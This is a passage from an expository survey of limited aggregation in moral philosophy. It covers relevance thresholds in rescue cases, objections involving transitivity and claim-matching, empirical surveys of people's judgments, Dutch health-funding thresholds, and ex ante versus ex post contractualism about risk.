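Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality often works this way. Suppose you have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker for several months. This would be generous but not obligatory, and you would rather live alone. Then a friend asks to stay, and you once promised to return a similar favour. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. Since you now have to give up your privacy either way, you would rather do more good with the room, so you take in the asylum seeker. Your friend's request has changed what you should do even though you turn it down, and if you had forgotten whether the friend asked, you should check. Voorhoeve thinks that respect for a dying person similarly rules out saving other people's fingers instead of that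 person's life, but not saving other people from paraplegia.

This shows that an option nobody takes can affect what is right. But the dying person's claim may not work like the promise. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, objects that Voorhoeve's solution does not fit his own rationale. With only two groups, people about to lose a finger should give way because somebody's life depends on it. With three groups, the dying person will die even if they give way. They would be giving up their fingers for the people facing paraplegia, and they have no such reason to yield to those people's claims. Van Gils finds no answer to this and would apply Voorhoeve's test only to choices between two groups. This restriction is serious because hospitals and governments usually have many options.

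Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* defends Voorhoeve on transitivity, though it criticizes his procedure on other grounds. Tomlin thinks it would be troubling if "better than" went in a circle, but much less so if "ought to be chosen over" did. Even a utilitarian can face a circle of the second kind. Suppose three candidates want a prize, and everybody else would be happiest if A won, less happy if B did, and least happy if C did. But C would be so miserable about losing to A that this outweighs everyone else's preference for A. The utilitarian should then choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Utilitarians can answer that "A wins and C is miserable" is a different option from "A wins against B". But a defender of relevance can likewise answer that saving fingers while leaving somebody to die is a different option from saving fingers when nobody is dying.

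### Choosing from the circle

Mann believes that Voorhoeve gets the right result in the three-way choice but for the wrong reason. He treats relevance as global, so once a claim is irrelevant to any competing claim, it no longer counts anywhere in the choice. Suppose the rescuer has these options:

- Save one person from death (100).
- Save ten people from paraplegia (400).
- Save nine different people from paraplegia and 1,000 people from losing a finger (360 plus 5,000).

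The third option wins both of its pairwise comparisons. It beats the first by 360 to 100 even without the fingers, and it beats the second because fingers are relevant to paraplegia and so count in that comparison. But under global relevance, fingers don't count anywhere in the choice because a death is also at stake, so the rescuer must choose the second option and prevent one more paraplegia instead of saving 1,000 fingers. The dying person gains nothing from this, and Mann thinks respect for that person requires only that fingers have no weight against their claim.

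Global relevance also has a problem when a person has more than two possible outcomes. Suppose one person and 20,000 others are in danger, and the rescuer has three options: save everyone but leave the 20,000 with headaches, save the 20,000 without headaches but let the one die, or do nothing and let everyone die. If claims measure how far each person ends up above their worst possible outcome, the first option satisfies claims totalling 1,999,900 and the second 2,000,000. All the claims are close to 100, so they are all relevant. The procedure then requires letting one person die to prevent headaches, merely because letting everyone die was also possible. Mann tries two other baselines and finds counterexamples to both. She concludes that one should measure claims, and judge their relevance, separately for each pair of options.

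Pairwise comparisons alone don't settle whether to save the dying person, prevent the paraplegias or save the fingers, since each option wins once and loses once. Campbell Brown would permit all three, but this allows the rescuer to save the fingers and let somebody die. Mann compares how badly each option loses. If three boxers have each won one match and lost one, a boxer who lost by a knockout has done worse than those who lost on points. A rescuer who saves the dying person can cite a claim of 100 against the people facing paraplegia, who had the stronger case, and one who prevents the paraplegias can cite 120 against the people losing fingers. Saving the fingers loses worst, because the rescuer can cite nothing against the dying person, to whose claim the fingers are irrelevant.

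Mann's rule selects the option in whose favour the most can be cited against the option that defeats it. Here, that option is preventing the paraplegias. When several options defeat an option, she uses the defeater against which the least can be cited. If one option wins every pairwise comparison, the rescuer chooses it. The rule gives sensible answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of unchosen options. If the route to the dying person closes, the rescuer still has to switch from the paraplegias to the fingers.

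### When both sides contain small and large claims

Tomlin found a different problem, which arises when people in the same group have claims of different strengths, even if there are only two options. A rescuer is about to save three people from paraplegia instead of one from death, because the three claims add up to 120 and the dying person's claim is 100. Then five people who would each lose a finger join the dying person's group, and 1,000 more join the other group.

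| | Death side | Paraplegia side |
|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 1 death: 100 | 3 paraplegias: 120 |
| Added claims | 5 lost fingers | 1,000 lost fingers |
| Strongest competing claim | 40 | 100 |
| Needed to count | 4 | 10 |
| Weight of the added claims | 25 | 0 |
| New total | 125 | 120 |

The rescuer must now save the death side, although the other side gained two hundred times as many people with the same injury. The five finger injuries on the death side count because the strongest claim against them is a paraplegia, while the 1,000 on the other side don't count because they compete with a death. A loss of 4 points would also count on the death side, even though a loss of 9 points would not count on the other. This violates a principle Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims.

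Respect cannot explain the change. Leaving the dying person in order to save three people from paraplegia was respectful enough before the others arrived, and saving 1,000 fingers as well does not make it less respectful.

The problem comes from comparing each claim with the strongest claim on the opposite side. One could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side. None of the fingers would then count, and the three would win by 120 to 100 as before. But Tomlin shows that this rule has an even stranger result. Suppose a lifeboat crew is on its way to save 25 people's fingers instead of preventing three paraplegias, since 125 is more than 120. The crew then learns that somebody in the group of 25 is also dying, which gives them even more reason to go there. Yet under this rule they must turn around, because the death makes the fingers on its own side irrelevant, leaving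 100 against 120. Tomlin objects that adding a claim to a group should never make saving that group less justified.

Tomlin also considers a rule that makes every claim relevant if an equally strong or weaker claim is relevant anywhere in the choice. This treats all claims to save a finger alike, but adding a claim to the dying person's side can make that side lose. Suppose a life counts for 100 and a finger for 5. If we can save either one person's life or 1,000 other people's fingers, the rule tells us to save the life. But if saving the life would also save someone's finger, that person's claim is relevant to the equally strong claims on the other side. All the finger claims then become relevant, and the 1,000 fingers outweigh the life and the one finger by 5,000 to 105. He doubts that any rule of this kind can avoid both problems. Applying different standards to different claims can treat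 equal claims unequally, while applying one standard to all claims can make an additional claim count against its own side.

In *The relevance view*, Mann replies to Tomlin and defends the original standard, which compares each claim with the strongest claim on the opposite side. Anyone who accepts that defence must accept that five fingers can count while 1,000 do not. Most of the other replies change how claims offset one another.

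### Matching claims in sequence

Tadros suggests that relevance might be local. On this view, a finger can never offset a death, but it can still offset a paraplegia in the same choice. Van Gils and Tomlin developed this into a procedure called Sequential Claims-Matching, following a suggestion by Garrett Cullity. The rescuer starts with the strongest claim and looks for relevant claims on the other side that are weighty enough to match it. After setting the matched claims aside, the rescuer repeats the process with the strongest claim that remains. In the mixed case it works like this:

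1. The death (100) is the strongest claim. Two and a half paraplegias match it, leaving half a paraplegia (20).
2. Four of the fingers on the death side match the half paraplegia, leaving one finger on that side.
3. One of the 1,000 fingers on the other side matches that one, leaving 999.
4. Only the paraplegia side has claims left, so the rescuer saves that side.

The procedure also lets the lifeboat continue, because two and a half paraplegias balance the death, and the loss of the 25 fingers easily outweighs the remaining half of a paraplegia.

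It is odd to compare half a paraplegia with anyone's claim, and van Gils admits that the procedure includes no method for doing so. Suppose that instead of the fingers, ten people who would each lose 3 points join the death side. If their claims must be relevant to a whole paraplegia, each needs at least 4 points, so they do not count and the paraplegia side wins. If their claims need only be relevant to the remaining half, 2 points is enough, and the death side wins by 30 to 20.

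The result can also depend on which claims the rescuer matches first. Suppose one side has one case of paraplegia and 1,000 losses of 1 point, while the other has two losses of 20 points and eight lost fingers. Either the two 20-point losses or the eight fingers can exactly match the paraplegia. If the rescuer matches the 20-point losses first, the fingers remain, and the 1,000 small losses outweigh them. If the rescuer matches the fingers first, the 20-point losses remain, and no number of 1-point losses can count against them. Van Gils considers always using the strongest available claims, doing whatever favours the person with the most at stake, or permitting the rescuer to save either side.

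### A sore throat and a veto

In an example from Kamm, a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Under purely local relevance, the two deaths balance each other, the sore throat is left over, and the rescuer must save the second person. Under global relevance, the sore throat never counts because it competes with a death, so the rescuer may save either person or give them equal chances. Kamm thinks a sore throat should not settle who lives, but some defenders of local relevance, including van Gils and Tomlin, are willing to let it break the tie.

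If the sore throat breaks the tie, the person on their own loses a fair chance of survival because of an ailment that will be gone in a few days. But when two options are otherwise equal, curing a sore throat seems a better reason to choose one than no reason at all. The case alone probably won't persuade anyone to give up local relevance.

Joe Horton has a more damaging example. A rescuer chooses between preventing one death and saving 1,000 fingers, and rightly saves the life. Then three people facing paraplegia join each side. In Sequential Claims-Matching, two and a half of the paraplegias on the fingers' side match the death. That leaves only paraplegias to weigh against the fingers, and the fingers outweigh them. So the rescuer leaves somebody to die even though both sides gained the same claims. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, makes the result more extreme.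 The rescuer would switch to the fingers even if a hundred people facing paraplegia joined the dying person and only three joined the other side, because the fingers' claims total 5,000 against the 3,980 that remain.

Steuwer combines local and global relevance to avoid this. His rescuer matches claims from the strongest down, but anyone with a strong claim can veto claims that are irrelevant to it if counting them would prevent that person's rescue. In Horton's example, the dying person vetoes the finger claims and is saved. In Kamm's example, the person on their own vetoes the sore throat claim. In the lifeboat case, the dying person has no reason to veto the finger claims, because counting them helps to bring the boat. In Tomlin's mixed case, a veto would make no difference, because the dying person would lose to the three paraplegia claims even without the finger claims.

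This is also the most contractualist version of limited aggregation. Steuwer starts from the principle that the rescuer owes a respectful justification to everyone she fails to save. She can justify her choice to a dying person by saying that others faced paraplegia, but not by saying that others had headaches. Steuwer compares matching to pairing off the members of two groups, which can show that one group is larger without counting. The comparison works for equal claims, but for unequal claims the rescuer still has to add, because two and a half paraplegias match a death only after someone has weighed them against it.

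The veto also has a drawback. Suppose one side has a death and five lost fingers and the other has three paraplegias. Those who would lose fingers count as the dying person's allies, so the death side wins by 125 to 120. Now add one more dying person to each side. The one on the paraplegia side can veto the fingers, and without them that side wins by 220 to 200. Adding identical claims to both sides changes the result. Steuwer accepts this because the rescuer now owes a justification to someone whose life is at stake on each side. Hart thinks that Steuwer's view still has a version of the problem that Horton found.

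Hart prefers to match each claim first with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. Suppose a hundred people facing paraplegia are grouped with the dying person, and three others facing paraplegia are grouped with the people who would lose fingers. The three are matched with three of the hundred. No claim that could offset the death remains on the other side, so the rescuer saves the dying person. Hart argues that this order is also more respectful, because people lose out to others with injuries like their own.

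### The case for always adding

Horton concludes from such examples that one should always aggregate. The second part of his argument is about combining choices. Under limited aggregation, a rescuer should prevent three paraplegias rather than one death, and save 1,000 fingers rather than prevent a hundred paraplegias. But if the rescuer must choose between preventing the death and the hundred paraplegias together, and preventing the three paraplegias and saving the 1,000 fingers together, Hart's rule favours the first option, even though it combines the losing groups from the separate choices.

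Steuwer and Hart both point out that no limited view can escape this kind of reversal. If one divides the same people differently, the death beats the 1,000 fingers and the hundred paraplegias beat the three, so the groups that lost before now win. A view on which the combined winners always win would therefore have to prefer each side to the other. Hart compares the groups to football teams, since a team with the better player in every position can still lose to one that plays better together. Similarly, merging two choices brings fingers into competition with a death.

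Horton makes the reversal look absurd with an example in which a rescuer faces two pairs of buttons and may press one button in each pair. If the rescuer's arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, the rescuer should press the winning button in each pair in turn. With slightly longer arms, the rescuer could permissibly press both losing buttons together. Hart answers that whether to treat the choices separately depends on whether pressing one button restricts the choice in the other pair, not on the rescuer's reach. In Horton's example it doesn't, so the rescuer should treat the choices separately in either case.

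This deals with the arms, but oddly, two separately correct choices still bring about the outcome that the view forbids when the groups come as packages. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, blames the principles about sequences of choices that make this seem impossible. He argues that they also conflict with common intuitions about options on a par and about people's freedom to favour their own interests.

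A simpler argument for always adding claims uses a chain of small steps. Each group below outweighs the one before it, and its members' claims are strong enough to be relevant to the claims of the previous group.

| Group | Points lost by each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 100 | 100 |
| 3 paraplegias | 40 | 120 |
| 25 lost fingers | 5 | 125 |
| 260 minor injuries | 0.5 | 130 |
| 2,700 bruises | 0.05 | 135 |
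| 14,000 headaches | 0.01 | 140 |

If "ought to be chosen over" is transitive, the rescuer should prevent 14,000 headaches instead of a death. Anyone who denies this has to give up transitivity or reject one of the steps. Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead cite the circularity of limited aggregation as a reason to reject it. Halstead also argues that adding and not adding can be combined in endless ways, and that a combination chosen to fit people's intuitions is ad hoc. Voorhoeve answers that moral principles and judgments about cases should support each other, as they do elsewhere in ethics, and that his rule also has an independent rationale.

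Liao and Lim keep transitivity and reject a step. They draw a fixed line between claims that affect people's basic capacities and claims that do not. Death, paralysis and lost fingers are above the line, while liver spots and hangovers are below it. Claims above the line can all be added up against one another, and no number of claims below it can outweigh one above. This removes the circle, but it means that 21 lost fingers outweigh a death, as they do if one sums all claims. It also means that no number of harms just below the line outweighs one harm just above it, even if the two are almost indistinguishable. Liao and Lim also permit the rescuer to satisfy either set of claims when all are below the line, so the rescuer could cure one hangover instead of a million.

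Always adding claims is the simplest way to avoid all these problems, but it implies that some number of headaches outweighs a death. The objection that intuition is unreliable when the numbers are vast does not apply to the case of the fingers, because 21 of them are enough to outweigh a death and anyone can picture 21 people. Mann (2026) also tries to answer this objection in *The Relevance View*.

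The philosopher Daniel Hausman observes that public health systems treat minor ailments although they could spend the money on saving lives, and that few people object. This may suggest that people accept adding claims. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become serious, as when a cold leads to a lung infection. Citizens may also pay more towards a system that treats their minor ailments, in which case the treatment takes nothing from people who are dying.

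Neither explanation applied in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. They recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for life-threatening appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. Voorhoeve takes the public outcry that followed as evidence for his view. But the outcry supports limited aggregation no more than it supports the stricter view that the strongest claim always wins, since both put the appendicitis first.

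## What people judge when asked

Philosophers who set a relevance threshold often have only intuition to go on in locating it. Whose intuition matters depends on what makes a moral judgment correct. If facts about reasons do not depend on anyone's attitudes, as Scanlon thinks, people's judgments are at most evidence about those facts. But if attitudes determine what is right, they may also determine how strong a claim must be to count, and a survey could help find the threshold. Public institutions have another reason to survey people, because they spend the public's money and people may not tolerate decisions that offend their sense of justice.

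### Ten deaths against any number of cysts

For *Partial Aggregation* (2025), the philosophers Kneer and Viehoff recruited 127 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 77 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Participants read about Dr Smith, who runs a remote hospital and can afford one new operating room. The room could be used to treat either ten patients per quarter with acute appendicitis, who would otherwise die, or a larger number with ganglion cysts, pea-sized bumps on the hand that cause mild pain about once a month. Participants either entered the number of cyst patients at which they thought Dr Smith should choose to treat the cysts, or answered that no number was high enough.

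They did the same for every pairing of four conditions. The other two were chronic knee damage and meningioma, a non-cancerous growth in the lining of the brain that causes constant and often severe headaches. The table shows how many respondents said that no number of people with the milder condition could outweigh ten with the more serious one.

| Ten patients with | Any number with meningioma | Any number with knee damage | Any number with cysts |
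|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Meningioma | – | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | – | – | 86% |

Kneer and Viehoff conclude that limited aggregation has robust support, because 58 per cent of participants refused to aggregate in some comparisons but not in others. Another 39 per cent refused in all six, as the unmodified version of Scanlon's test requires, and 3 per cent (two people) never refused. But the 58 per cent counted as limited aggregators include anyone who refused in five comparisons and gave a number in only one. Philosophers proposed limited aggregation partly so that many serious injuries could outweigh a death, yet two thirds of these participants would not let any number of meningiomas outweigh ten deaths. The study also had only 77 participants, so the margin of error on the 58 per cent is about 11 percentage points either way.

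### The same cysts in earlier surveys

Kneer and Viehoff adapted their medical conditions from a 1996 study in which Ubel and colleagues questioned 42 American university students. Only 40.5 per cent of the students said that curing any number of cysts would never match curing ten cases of appendicitis, and only 4.8 per cent said the same of meningiomas. The wording probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Ubel and colleagues asked how many cures would "equal the benefit" of saving the ten. Voorhoeve (2018) points out in *Balancing small against large burdens* that someone can believe that curing millions of cysts would produce the greater benefit and still think it wrong to let ten people die for it. The students also had to write in "no number" or "infinity", whereas Kneer and Viehoff offered refusal as an option.

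Other early studies had different faults. In 1998 Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas asked 83 Spanish students to choose between saving ten newborns and treating a very large number of people, such as 100,000, for a lesser ailment. They reported only the median answers, which do not show how many individuals combined the two judgments that make up limited aggregation. The use of newborns may also have affected the answers, because some people think a newborn has a weaker claim to life than an adult.

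Damschroder and colleagues (2007) had a much better sample, 827 people chosen to represent the American public, but the mildest harm they described was paralysis of one foot. Even so, 40 per cent would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, but only 7 per cent would if the million had paraplegia. Cowell and colleagues (2015) asked 642 British and Norwegian students about taking £1 from each of any number of rich people to help one poor person. A third gave answers that fit limited aggregation, but a rich person might be no worse off for losing £1.

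Rueger's 2015 online survey asked the right question, which was whom one should save. Voorhoeve (2018) reports in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* that the 532 respondents were mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. Thousands received the link, and those who replied had probably already thought about the topic.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) tried to avoid these problems in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* They recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, another website for paid participants, and analysed 389 of 446 responses. Most of the people they left out had not ranked the three illnesses in the intended order of severity. Participants advised a health-care director whether to fund a cure for a fatal autoimmune disorder or for a fungal nail disease, and then whether to fund a cure for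 the fatal disorder or for paraplegia. At first each programme would cure 100 people. Anyone who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be an equally good choice. They could give a number, say that there was one but they did not know it, or say that no number was large enough.

In the British survey, 71 per cent said that no number of nail cures was large enough, but only 13 per cent said so of paraplegia. In Kneer and Viehoff's American experiment, 68 per cent said so of meningioma. Part of the reason for the gap between the paraplegia and meningioma figures may be that the British participants could say they did not know the number, while American participants who felt the same way had to invent a figure or refuse.

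| Survey | Participants | Always aggregate | Aggregate in some cases | Never aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 42 | 59.5% | 35.7% | 4.8% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 827 | 76.4% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| Rueger | 532 | 4.1% | 63.9% | 31.2% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 389 | 12% | 33% | 12% |
| Kneer and Viehoff | 77 | 3% | 58% | 39% |

Voorhoeve worked out the first two rows from the published data, using some assumptions. The shares vary too much to show how common limited aggregation is, but at least a substantial minority seems to accept it in every survey.

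The row for Luptakova and Voorhoeve leaves out 44 per cent of their respondents, whose answers fit none of the three views. Most of these respondents gave equal priority to curing 100 people of the fatal disorder and 100 of paraplegia, or put paraplegia first, although summing, leximin and limited aggregation all favour the 100 who would die. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some respondents may agree with Taurek that a third party is allowed to side with someone who would save their own legs rather than a stranger's life.

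There are also less philosophical explanations. On severity, respondents were asked how difficult it is to live with each illness, not how bad it is to die from it, and on average they put paraplegia only 23 points out of 100 below the fatal disorder. Other respondents may simply dislike choosing between patients. When Damschroder and colleagues reminded people that the group they passed over would go untreated, only 12 per cent gave equal priority to conditions of different severity, compared with 43 per cent when people were asked which group would benefit more.

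### Letting a headache decide who lives

Kneer and Viehoff's second experiment, with 109 participants from Prolific, used a version of Kamm's sore throat case. A king cobra has bitten Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and Sally has only one dose of antidote. She also has an aspirin, and Ms Jones's husband has a mild headache that will pass in half an hour. Sally can either save Ms Smith, or both save Ms Jones and cure the headache, or flip a coin. Other participants read a version in which Mr Jones has caught "Tolerabilis", an invented disease that will cause a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treats it now.

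*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a larger version of this experiment, called Snake, and two new cases. In Ambulance, a shift leader has one ambulance for two accidents, and each driver will become paraplegic without it. A second person at one of the accidents has a bruised ankle or will lose a finger. In Drone, participants choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone. Five civilians will die either way, but one of the two buildings has a beautiful garden or is a landmark.

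| Case | Participants | Coin flip when the extra benefit is small | Coin flip when it is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Viehoff's second experiment | 109 | 55.2% (mild headache) | 21.6% (weekly headaches) |
| Snake | 309 | 65.4% (mild headache) | 36.6% (weekly headaches) |
| Ambulance | 323 | About half (bruised ankle) | About a third (lost finger) |
| Drone | 207 | 54% (garden) | 18% (landmark) |

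In each case, many people ignore a small extra benefit so that both sides get an equal chance, but far fewer do so when the benefit is larger. Whether participants imagined themselves or someone else as the rescuer made no significant difference in Snake. When the lost finger in Ambulance belonged to one of the drivers, nearly everyone sent the ambulance to that driver, who then had the stronger claim.

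These results fit poorly with purely local relevance, on which even a mild headache must break the tie once the two deaths have cancelled out. They do not fit a single threshold for relevance to death very well either. Weekly mild headaches are not much worse than a cyst that hurts once a month, and 94 per cent of Kneer and Viehoff's first group said that no number of cysts outweighs ten deaths. Yet 58.8 per cent of participants in Snake let one person's weekly headaches decide which of two people would live.

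Bourguignon and Mossé's explanation of the coin flip in *How to Count Sore Throats* could account for this. They argue that letting a sore throat break the tie is disrespectful because it makes somebody give up a fair 50 per cent chance of living. The smaller claim then competes with that chance instead of a whole life. If a life is worth 100 points, the chance is worth 50, and the relevance threshold is one tenth, a claim of 5 points can break a tie between two deaths but is too weak to count against a certain death.

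Drone raises a different problem for contractualists. More than 91 per cent of participants judged the two groups' claims equally strong, yet most of them still chose who would die on the basis of the landmark. Scanlon's test counts a building's value only where losing it would matter to somebody, so these participants relied on something other than individual complaints.

### What people would give up themselves

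Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment examined whether relevance depends, as Voorhoeve thinks, on what people may keep for themselves. The 138 participants first read about a hospital near a sawmill that could either save many severed fingers or prevent one death per quarter, and 65.9 per cent said that no number of fingers would outweigh the one death. Participants then imagined that they could rescue a man from a burning building only by injuring themselves, and chose the most serious injury they would be morally required to accept.

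If Voorhoeve is right, people who think that no number of fingers outweighs a life should also think that they must give up a finger to save a life. But 40.7 per cent of them said they were required to accept only something less serious than losing a finger. Among those who would add up the fingers, 60.3 per cent said this. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction Voorhoeve's account predicts, but the overall correlation between the two answers was weak (0.16) and just missed significance. About three in five participants gave a pair of answers that his account allows, compared with the half or so expected if the answers were unrelated.

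As Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge, this does not refute Voorhoeve, whose claim is about what people may do, not what they believe they may do. It matters more to anyone who thinks attitudes determine relevance, because they cannot assume that people's views about their own sacrifices and about other people's claims will produce the same threshold.

### Are large numbers simply hard to grasp?

A utilitarian can grant that most people refuse to add up cysts and deny that the refusal tells us anything about morality. Voorhoeve develops an explanation of the refusal from the work of the psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, who suggest that saving 88 people feels hardly any better than saving 87. Suppose each further cyst cured feels less valuable than the one before, and their total felt value approaches a ceiling. If this ceiling is below the felt value of saving ten lives, no number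 of cysts will seem enough. The ceiling for curing meningiomas could be higher, which would explain why some people add those up. Slovic and Västfjäll regard the feeling as a mistake, since the 88th person's life is worth as much as the first person's.

Some evidence suggests that people perceive numbers this way. Young children, and adults without schooling in some Amazonian tribes, place 3 halfway along a line from 0 to 10. By about age ten, though, schoolchildren put 3 in the right place.

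Educated adults may therefore not perceive numbers this way. Voorhoeve adds that the untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm grows without limit. If felt value grew logarithmically, some number of cysts would match ten lives, though that number might be larger than any a participant would think to write down.

Some refusals seem to depend on the size of the numbers. Damschroder and colleagues asked people who had refused to cure even a million others instead of ten quadriplegics whether any number in the world would be enough. Of these, 59 per cent still said no, so up to two fifths of the refusals may have depended on the limit of a million. The coin flips are harder to explain this way, because Sally has to think about only two lives and one headache, and most participants in Snake still refused to let the headache count.

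Voorhoeve proposes a further test, based on circular choices. A relevance threshold can produce them, as it does with death, paraplegia and lost fingers. If people's sense of value merely levels off as numbers grow, their choices cannot be circular, because each option has the same felt value in every comparison. Kneer and Viehoff's participants made the comparisons this test needs, but few of them can have made circular choices among deaths, meningiomas and cysts, because only 18 per cent gave any number of cysts that would outweigh ten meningiomas. Misperception of large numbers therefore remains a possible explanation for some refusals, but there is little direct evidence for it.

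### From survey answers to a threshold

Small online samples can reliably show that changing a case changes people's answers, because researchers assign participants to the versions at random. The effect of a larger extra benefit on coin flips is the most secure finding here because it recurs across several cases. Such samples are much less reliable for estimating what share of a population holds a view, and Kneer and Viehoff caution against generalizing from Americans to other societies. Larger studies are feasible. Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?* covers more than 14,000 people in 12 countries, though it concerns a different choice.

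Luptakova and Voorhoeve's survey took about six minutes on average, with no discussion, and earlier research found that discussion can change people's answers. A bigger sample would not make the answers more considered or show how to turn conflicting answers into one threshold. Adopting the majority's threshold would settle by vote when to add claims, and voting is itself a way of aggregating preferences.

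In 2006 a Dutch advisory council proposed figures for deciding which treatments public money should cover. It measured the yearly burden of an illness from 0, for no health problem, to 1, for death. Public money would not pay for treating burdens below 0.1, such as toenail fungus. Above that level, the health system would pay at most €80,000 times the burden for each healthy year gained. Voorhoeve calculates that under this proposal, curing twelve twenty-year-olds of paraplegia, which has a burden of 0.3, would take priority over saving one twenty-year-old's life. The council called its criteria socially acceptable but cited no evidence of what the public thought.

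The government at first rejected the proposal. By 2011 the cabinet planned to remove treatments for low-burden conditions from the basic insurance package, and the minister asked CVZ, the Dutch health insurance board, how this could work. The board found that it would often be inefficient to separate minor ailments that lead to complications from those that do not. In 2018 Voorhoeve described the plan as announced but not yet implemented.

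Zorginstituut Nederland, which advises the government on the package, uses three bands. It accepts costs of up to €20,000 per healthy year gained for burdens from 0.1 to 0.4, €50,000 for burdens up to 0.7 and €80,000 above that. It has no band below 0.1, which Luptakova and Voorhoeve take as a form of limited aggregation. Zorginstituut Nederland (2024) describes these limits as maximums in principle but allows higher spending for reasons of justice and solidarity.

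Voorhoeve defends the general idea but not the figure. A burden of 0.09 a year falls below the threshold, but over sixty years it adds up to 5.4 healthy years, and nobody is obliged to give up five years of life to save a stranger. He would measure the burden over a whole life and tentatively set the threshold at about four months of healthy life, or less. That is about 1/180 of the sixty years a twenty-year-old loses by dying. On the scale used for the rescue cases, any claim above roughly 0.55 points would count against a death. A headache would still be too weak, but a lost finger would count, and 21 lost fingers would outweigh a life. Two thirds of the people who read about the sawmill said that no number of lost fingers could outweigh a life.

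## Judging complaints before or after the outcome is known

In the rescue cases, the rescuer knows who will lose what. People who set speed limits, approve medicines or build bridges rarely know this. They know only that a policy will slightly change many people's chances of harm and will probably hurt somebody eventually. Anyone comparing complaints must therefore decide how to measure the complaint of a person who faces a risk. Ex ante contractualists measure it by the person's prospects before the outcome is known, multiplying each possible loss by its probability, whereas ex post contractualists measure it by what actually happens to the person.

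Suppose a treatment in the water supply would spare each of a million people a headache (0.01 points) but kill one of them (100 points). Nobody can tell who will die, so each person's risk is one in a million. Each person gains 0.01 points and has an expected loss of 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.0001, so nobody has a complaint and ex ante contractualism permits the treatment. Ex post contractualism forbids it, because one person ends up losing 100 points, while without the treatment nobody would have lost more than 0.01.

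Now suppose a blood test shows in advance that Nora is the person who will die. Her expected loss rises from 0.0001 to 100, so ex ante contractualism forbids the treatment too. The outcome is still that one person dies and the others escape a headache.

| | Strongest complaint against the treatment | Strongest complaint against going without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, victim unknown | 0 | 0.0099 | Permit |
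| Ex ante, victim named | 100 | 0.01 | Forbid |
| Ex post | 100 | 0.01 | Forbid |

### Deciding by people's prospects

Someone who would forbid the headache treatment may still judge by prospects when more is at stake. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless the government produces one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. If a paralysed leg is a loss of 20 points and death a loss of 100, each child's expected loss is 20 points with Vaccine 1 and 0.1 with Vaccine 2. Most people would choose Vaccine 2, although about a thousand children would die. Ex post contractualism requires Vaccine 1, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

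Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main argument. If a child, Clara, were the only patient, it would make sense to give her Vaccine 2, and she would have no complaint if she were unlucky. It would be odd if a child in the larger group had a complaint merely because someone else would have died if that child had survived. Frick thinks such a complaint also violates the individualist restriction, because it combines different children's losses across the possible outcomes.

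James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also recommends the ex ante version, since judging complaints by results would make most public policy hard to justify. Accepting this version means denying moral luck, the idea that chance can make one act wrong and an identical act right. On this view, if two lorry drivers take equal care and a child runs out in front of one of them, neither has acted wrongly.

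Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to allow terrible rules. Suppose a lottery selects a few people for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether or not they agree. Everyone might expect to gain from the discoveries, so nobody could object beforehand. Frick answers with a "decomposition test", which requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time. The lottery fails at the stage when the experimenters take an unwilling subject. Scanlon has since accepted the ex ante view.

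Kamm has a similar example, which Barbara Fried discusses in a critique of contractualist approaches to risk. A town lets its ambulance speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm accepts this policy, but she does not think the town may stop the driver from braking for a pedestrian in the ambulance's path, even if five patients would die as a result of the braking. She also allows that people might reasonably accept a small risk of dying to have headache cures at hand, but this would not justify letting someone die now in order to cure millions of headaches.

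Fried asks why the later moment should be decisive. Jane is the same person when she agrees to the ambulance policy and when she later wants to withdraw because she is the one in the road. Her change of mind is understandable, but it does not show that her first answer was the wrong one to rely on. A contractualist needs a further argument for giving her later answer priority, as the decomposition test does.

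### When everyone shares the risk equally

If a policy gives each of n people a benefit b and a probability p of losing L, nobody objects ex ante as long as b is greater than pL. Multiplying both sides by n gives nb > npL, which means the total benefit exceeds the total expected loss. So the ex ante test and summing agree when risks and benefits are spread evenly. The headache treatment would pass even if it killed 99 people out of the million, since each person would expect to lose 0.0099 points and gain 0.01. Harsanyi reached the same sum by giving an imagined chooser an equal chance of being anyone. Under the ex ante test, people know who they are, but this makes no difference when they all face the same odds.

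The ex ante test and summing can reach different verdicts when the odds are unequal. Suppose a city can put a toxic waste dump beside a poor town of 500 people, giving each resident a 1 per cent risk of death, an expected loss of 1 point. A remote site would endanger nobody but would impose on each of 100,000 taxpayers a burden equivalent to a headache, or 0.01 points. Summing favours the site beside the town, where the total expected loss is 500 points, over the remote site, where the total is 1,000. The ex ante test favours the remote site, because each resident's complaint is a hundred times as strong as each taxpayer's.

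### Named and unnamed victims

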